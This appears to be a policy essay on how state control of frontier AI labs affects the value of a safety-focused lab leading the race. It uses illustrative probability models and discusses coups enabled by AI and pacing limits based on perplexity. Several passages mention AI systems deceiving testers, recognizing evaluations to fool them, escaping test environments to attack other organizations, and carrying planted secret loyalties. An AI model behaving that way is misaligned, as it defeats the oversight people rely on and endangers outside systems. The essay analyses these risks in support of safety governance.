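Premise 1 is that the lab decides how fast to go. Officials have reportedly asked labs to slow one line of research, cryptography, and have not ordered any lab to speed up. Such a subordinate lab can still be more cautious than officials require. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and nothing officials have done so far would prevent that. A government that depended on the lab during a war might try to prevent it, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. If the state absorbed the lab, the project's leaders would set the pace. The lab's former managers could advise them, and its staff could resign.

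Releases (premise 2) are similar. The June order took models away from Anthropic's customers, but no official is known to have forced a lab to release a model it wanted to withhold. So a subordinate lab can't count on permission to sell a model, but it can still withhold one, which matters more for safety. An absorbed lab controls neither decision. The likely mistake also changes, because a private lab wants customers and may release a dangerous model too widely, while a government may keep a powerful model for a few of its own officials.

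State control weakens premise 3, that the lab sets limits on use, the most, because in Anthropic's case officials wanted fewer restrictions than the lab did. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit let it exclude Anthropic. A subordinate lab can still set limits for its ordinary customers, and it can refuse the state's business if it can withstand the consequences. Once the state absorbs the lab, it both owns and uses the model, so only the law and the project's internal rules limit what officials do with it.

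The lab's control over its models' values (premise 4) has better legal protection, but Claude Gov shows that a valued customer can get a more compliant model without ordering the lab to make one. Officials also have a technical reason to be careful, because demanding a model that refuses less might change its behavior in other ways nobody intended. Amodei describes training as more like growing something than building it, with many ways to go wrong. In a subordinate lab, the people who trained the model would still be there to notice such changes. In an absorbed lab, the existing weights would keep the old values, but the project would soon replace those models and could train the new ones differently.

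Premise 5 is that the lead gives the lab time for caution. The state can reduce that time by demanding more military work, or extend it by slowing the lab's rivals. If the state absorbed the lab, the race with China would continue. Barnett and Scher list both keeping a lead over other countries and avoiding misaligned AI among the tasks of a national project, and both tasks would use up the same lead time.

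### A simple model

Suppose one choice will matter more than all others, such as whether to keep training a model that has begun to deceive its testers. Let *s* be the chance that the state makes this choice. If the leading lab makes it, the chance of a safe choice is *a* when that lab is safety-focused and *c* when it is a rival. If the state makes it, the chance is *b1* when the safety-focused lab leads and *b2* when the rival does.

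With the safety-focused lab in the lead, the overall chance of a safe choice is (1 − s)a + s·b1. With the rival in the lead, it is (1 − s)c + s·b2. Subtracting gives the gain from having the safety-focused lab ahead:

gain = (1 − s)(a − c) + s(b1 − b2)

The table uses a = 0.8 and c = 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the quantities.

| Chance that the state decides (s) | Gain if b1 = b2 | Gain if b1 is 0.05 higher | Gain if b1 is 0.05 lower |
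|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

If the state's choice doesn't depend on who leads, the gain from having the careful lab in front falls by three quarters, from 0.20 to 0.05, as s rises from 0 to 0.75, even though the lab is as careful as before.

In practice s differs from one decision to another. It was close to 1 for the release of Fable 5 for most of June 2026, but has stayed close to 0 for the principles Anthropic trains into its commercial models. Officials also step in more often when a model is powerful. They showed little interest in who used Anthropic's early models but a great deal in who used Mythos. So a lab's everyday freedom is a poor guide to how much it will have when the most dangerous model arrives.

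The difference a − c is the value of a careful lab when it can act freely. It may be smaller than 0.2. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The difference can also shrink because Anthropic's example makes its competitors more careful. That would raise c and make it matter less who leads, but the world would be safer.

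The gain measures how much it matters who leads, not whether state control is good. Suppose b1 and b2 are both 0.7. Handing the choice to the state then lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.8 to 0.7 if the careful lab leads, and raises it from 0.6 to 0.7 if the rival leads. The less confident someone is that the careful lab will stay ahead, the more reason they have to support state control rather than resist it.

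A state that can only veto a release looks even better. Suppose the safe choice is to hold a model back, and officials would block it half the time. The model gets out only if both the lab and the officials allow it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, with the careful lab in the lead, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, with the rival. Both figures are half what they would be without the state, and having the careful lab in the lead still lowers the chance by 0.10. This calculation assumes that the lab and the officials make mistakes independently, but they often rely on the same tests, so a model that recognizes those tests could fool them both.

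### Influence or capture

If the state will probably make the decisive choice, most of the remaining case for a safety-focused leader depends on b1 − b2, the difference the leader makes to what officials choose.

Officials learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. A lab that looks hard for dangers and reports them gives the government a better chance of choosing well. A rival might not report them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's who check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some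 banks. Officials who listen to such evaluators don't have to rely on the lab's own account.

The leader's models matter too, because officials will use them, and the refusals a lab trains into a model can outlast the limits in its contract. This advantage lasts until someone retrains the model or the government switches to another one. Switching took the Pentagon only a few months.

On the other hand, the leading lab has the most to lose from angering officials, so it may start to soften its warnings, first in public and then in private. Classified work makes this worse, since staff who learn of a danger through it can't tell outsiders. A captured safety-focused lab could do more harm than a captured rival because people trust it. If Anthropic assured Congress that a military system was safe, members might ask fewer questions than they would of xAI. With s at 0.75 and the other numbers as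 before, the careful lab's lead does net harm once b1 is more than about 0.07 below b2.

Anthropic's behavior in the fall of 2026 doesn't look like capture, because Amodei still said openly that the September accord wasn't enough. Basu describes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed it, but he told reporters it was only "a start", and two months later he was asking for laws to require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

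There is less evidence that this candor changes what officials do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Hegseth still demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The labs' warnings about cryptography had more effect, as the NSA soon called for a faster move to stronger encryption. But OpenAI gave those warnings too, so they raised b2 as well as b1. The difference is probably positive but small. It is likely to be largest on technical questions that officials haven't decided yet, and close to zero once they have.

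### What a state can do that a lab can't

The best argument for state control is that a careful lab can't slow its competitors. Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first, embedded evaluators, by itself. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some useful forms of agreement would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which no company can negotiate. The White House has made a small start by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

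A state may also be better at protecting models from theft. Barnett and Scher's preferred plan needs even more state power than a national project. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it everywhere. They think an eventual halt might have to last decades. This plan is the only one of their four scenarios in which they rate the risk of losing control as low.

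Another question is who has the right to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI once accepted the principle behind this objection, writing in 2023 that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

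These advantages depend on officials using their power when the danger is greatest, and the record of 2026 isn't encouraging. In June the administration forced two models offline over a jailbreak that seems to have been narrow. In September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations, it asked the companies to police themselves, and Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. There may have been reasons for treating the cases differently, but the milder response followed the more alarming events. In the model's terms, b may be erratic rather than consistently high or low.

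### When the state is the danger

So far "safe" has mostly meant that people keep control of AI. State control could make that more likely, but it could also make it easier for a few people to take control of a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. According to Forethought's summary of the work, the most likely perpetrators are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The last two groups would gain influence over a lab's models as the lab became subordinate to the state.

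The authors describe three ways in which AI adds to the risk:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI that is loyal only to them.
2. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass their security tests and later act for whoever planted it.
3. A few senior people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They could build up their power with it until they were ready to move.

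Each kind of state control affects these risks differently. Subordination mostly affects the first risk. A lab that has accepted an any-lawful-use clause has fewer grounds to refuse a suspicious request, and the president's lawyers may decide what is lawful. Absorption also worsens the second and third risks, because officials would then control the training and could keep the best models for themselves. The courts, Congress and the opposition would not have comparable models, though a foreign rival might.

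Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects have rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, watch the labs more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

The Pentagon already uses several suppliers, as advised, though mainly to avoid depending on one company. This protects well against a secret loyalty planted by one lab, because the other labs' models wouldn't share it. It protects much less against an official who wants obedient AI, since he can choose whichever supplier objects least. The Pentagon got around Anthropic's use limits this way. To stop a coup by officials, the labs would need common limits that none of them would drop, or Congress would have to write the limits into law.

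This research is about AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. No one has staged such a coup, and nobody knows how well the remedies would work. But the institutions that would have to prevent one are taking shape now. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can block the use of AI they depend on, which removes one possible check. The memorandum would be easier to defend if it had replaced that check with another, such as a court or an inspector with the power to stop an unlawful use.

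A lab with no state supervision isn't safe either, because its own leaders could also attempt a coup. An executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model or keep a superhuman model for himself. The coup research therefore supports letting the government inspect labs and letting labs refuse the government, which rules out both full independence and absorption into the state.

State control also brings secrecy and military priorities, which can slow safety work even if nobody abuses power. If the government classified a lab's safety methods, universities couldn't look for their flaws and competitors couldn't copy them, and Amodei's race to the top depends on that copying. Officials who run a military program also have a reason to accept poorly understood models that work well enough, and Hegseth's January memorandum encouraged this.

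### Whether a leader can spend its lead on caution

Even a fully independent lab has to be willing and able to slow down. In late 2026 the two leading labs debated how they might do it.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring progress by perplexity. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the correct pieces is one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. A better model gives the correct pieces higher probabilities, so its perplexity and loss are lower.

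Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each lab not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". It also quotes a post by someone at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who said perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power because labs now gain so much from using their chips more efficiently.

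On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and for proof of sufficient safeguards before labs pass each threshold. In a commentary of the same name, Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right if the lab decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, but a threshold would bind the lab if outsiders made that decision.

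Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, a lab can game it, and it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which the loss figure doesn't cover. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

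In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading labs, a strict cap on perplexity would still allow about six months of ordinary progress each year, and perhaps as many as nine. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly, and labs that could no longer improve in pretraining would put more effort into post-training. So a cap could slow AI usefully, but it couldn't hold a model at a known level of danger.

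The two labs gave up some secrecy in this exchange, which is a real concession between competitors, though neither lost much time. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. But no lab's lead is long enough to give it the extra year or two he wants for alignment work, so a careful lab needs the others to slow down too, and probably needs a government to make them.

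*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release the companies' strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company.

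Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, and the lab gives up the revenue. But it doesn't slow the lab down, because the lab can still use the model to build the next one. The lab may even pull further ahead, since competitors can't study or copy the model. The model could also escape or be stolen, and Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

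Models that a lab keeps internal are more worrying when the state can use them. Suppose a lab decides that its best model is too dangerous to sell but lets an intelligence agency use it. This seems likely, since officials already test unreleased models and want a first look at code-breaking results. A few executives and officials would then have sole access to the strongest AI in the country, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one of the conditions for a coup. The decision to hold a model back from the market therefore also needs scrutiny from evaluators who report to neither the lab nor the agency.

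### Staying at the labs or leaving

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, thinks people who care about safety should no longer work at frontier AI companies. He made this case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on October 8 to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. For years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions, which he now calls motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He could not keep doing this once ChatGPT was released. In September, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are "locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

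The usual argument for careful people staying at a lab is that if they leave, less careful people will build the same systems. That argument is strong when the lab makes the decisive choice and weaker when the state does. Suppose departures lower a, the chance that the careful lab chooses safely, from 0.8 to 0.7, while the people who leave become evaluators, regulators and advisers and raise the state's chance of choosing safely by 0.05. If the careful lab leads and makes its own decisions, the departures reduce the chance of a safe choice by 0.10. If s, the chance that the state decides, is 0.75, they raise it by about 0.01. The departures make a safe choice more likely whenever s is above two thirds.

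These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and the second effect is easy to overestimate. Officials may ignore former lab staff, whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. People who stay can also refuse to build what officials or executives ask for, which outsiders can't do. Much of their leverage comes from being hard to replace, and they can use it only once if they refuse by resigning.

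Some people can keep part of an insider's access and part of an outsider's freedom to speak. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, one of the organizations Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator can look inside a lab without working for it, and can tell outsiders what the lab's employees might hesitate to say.
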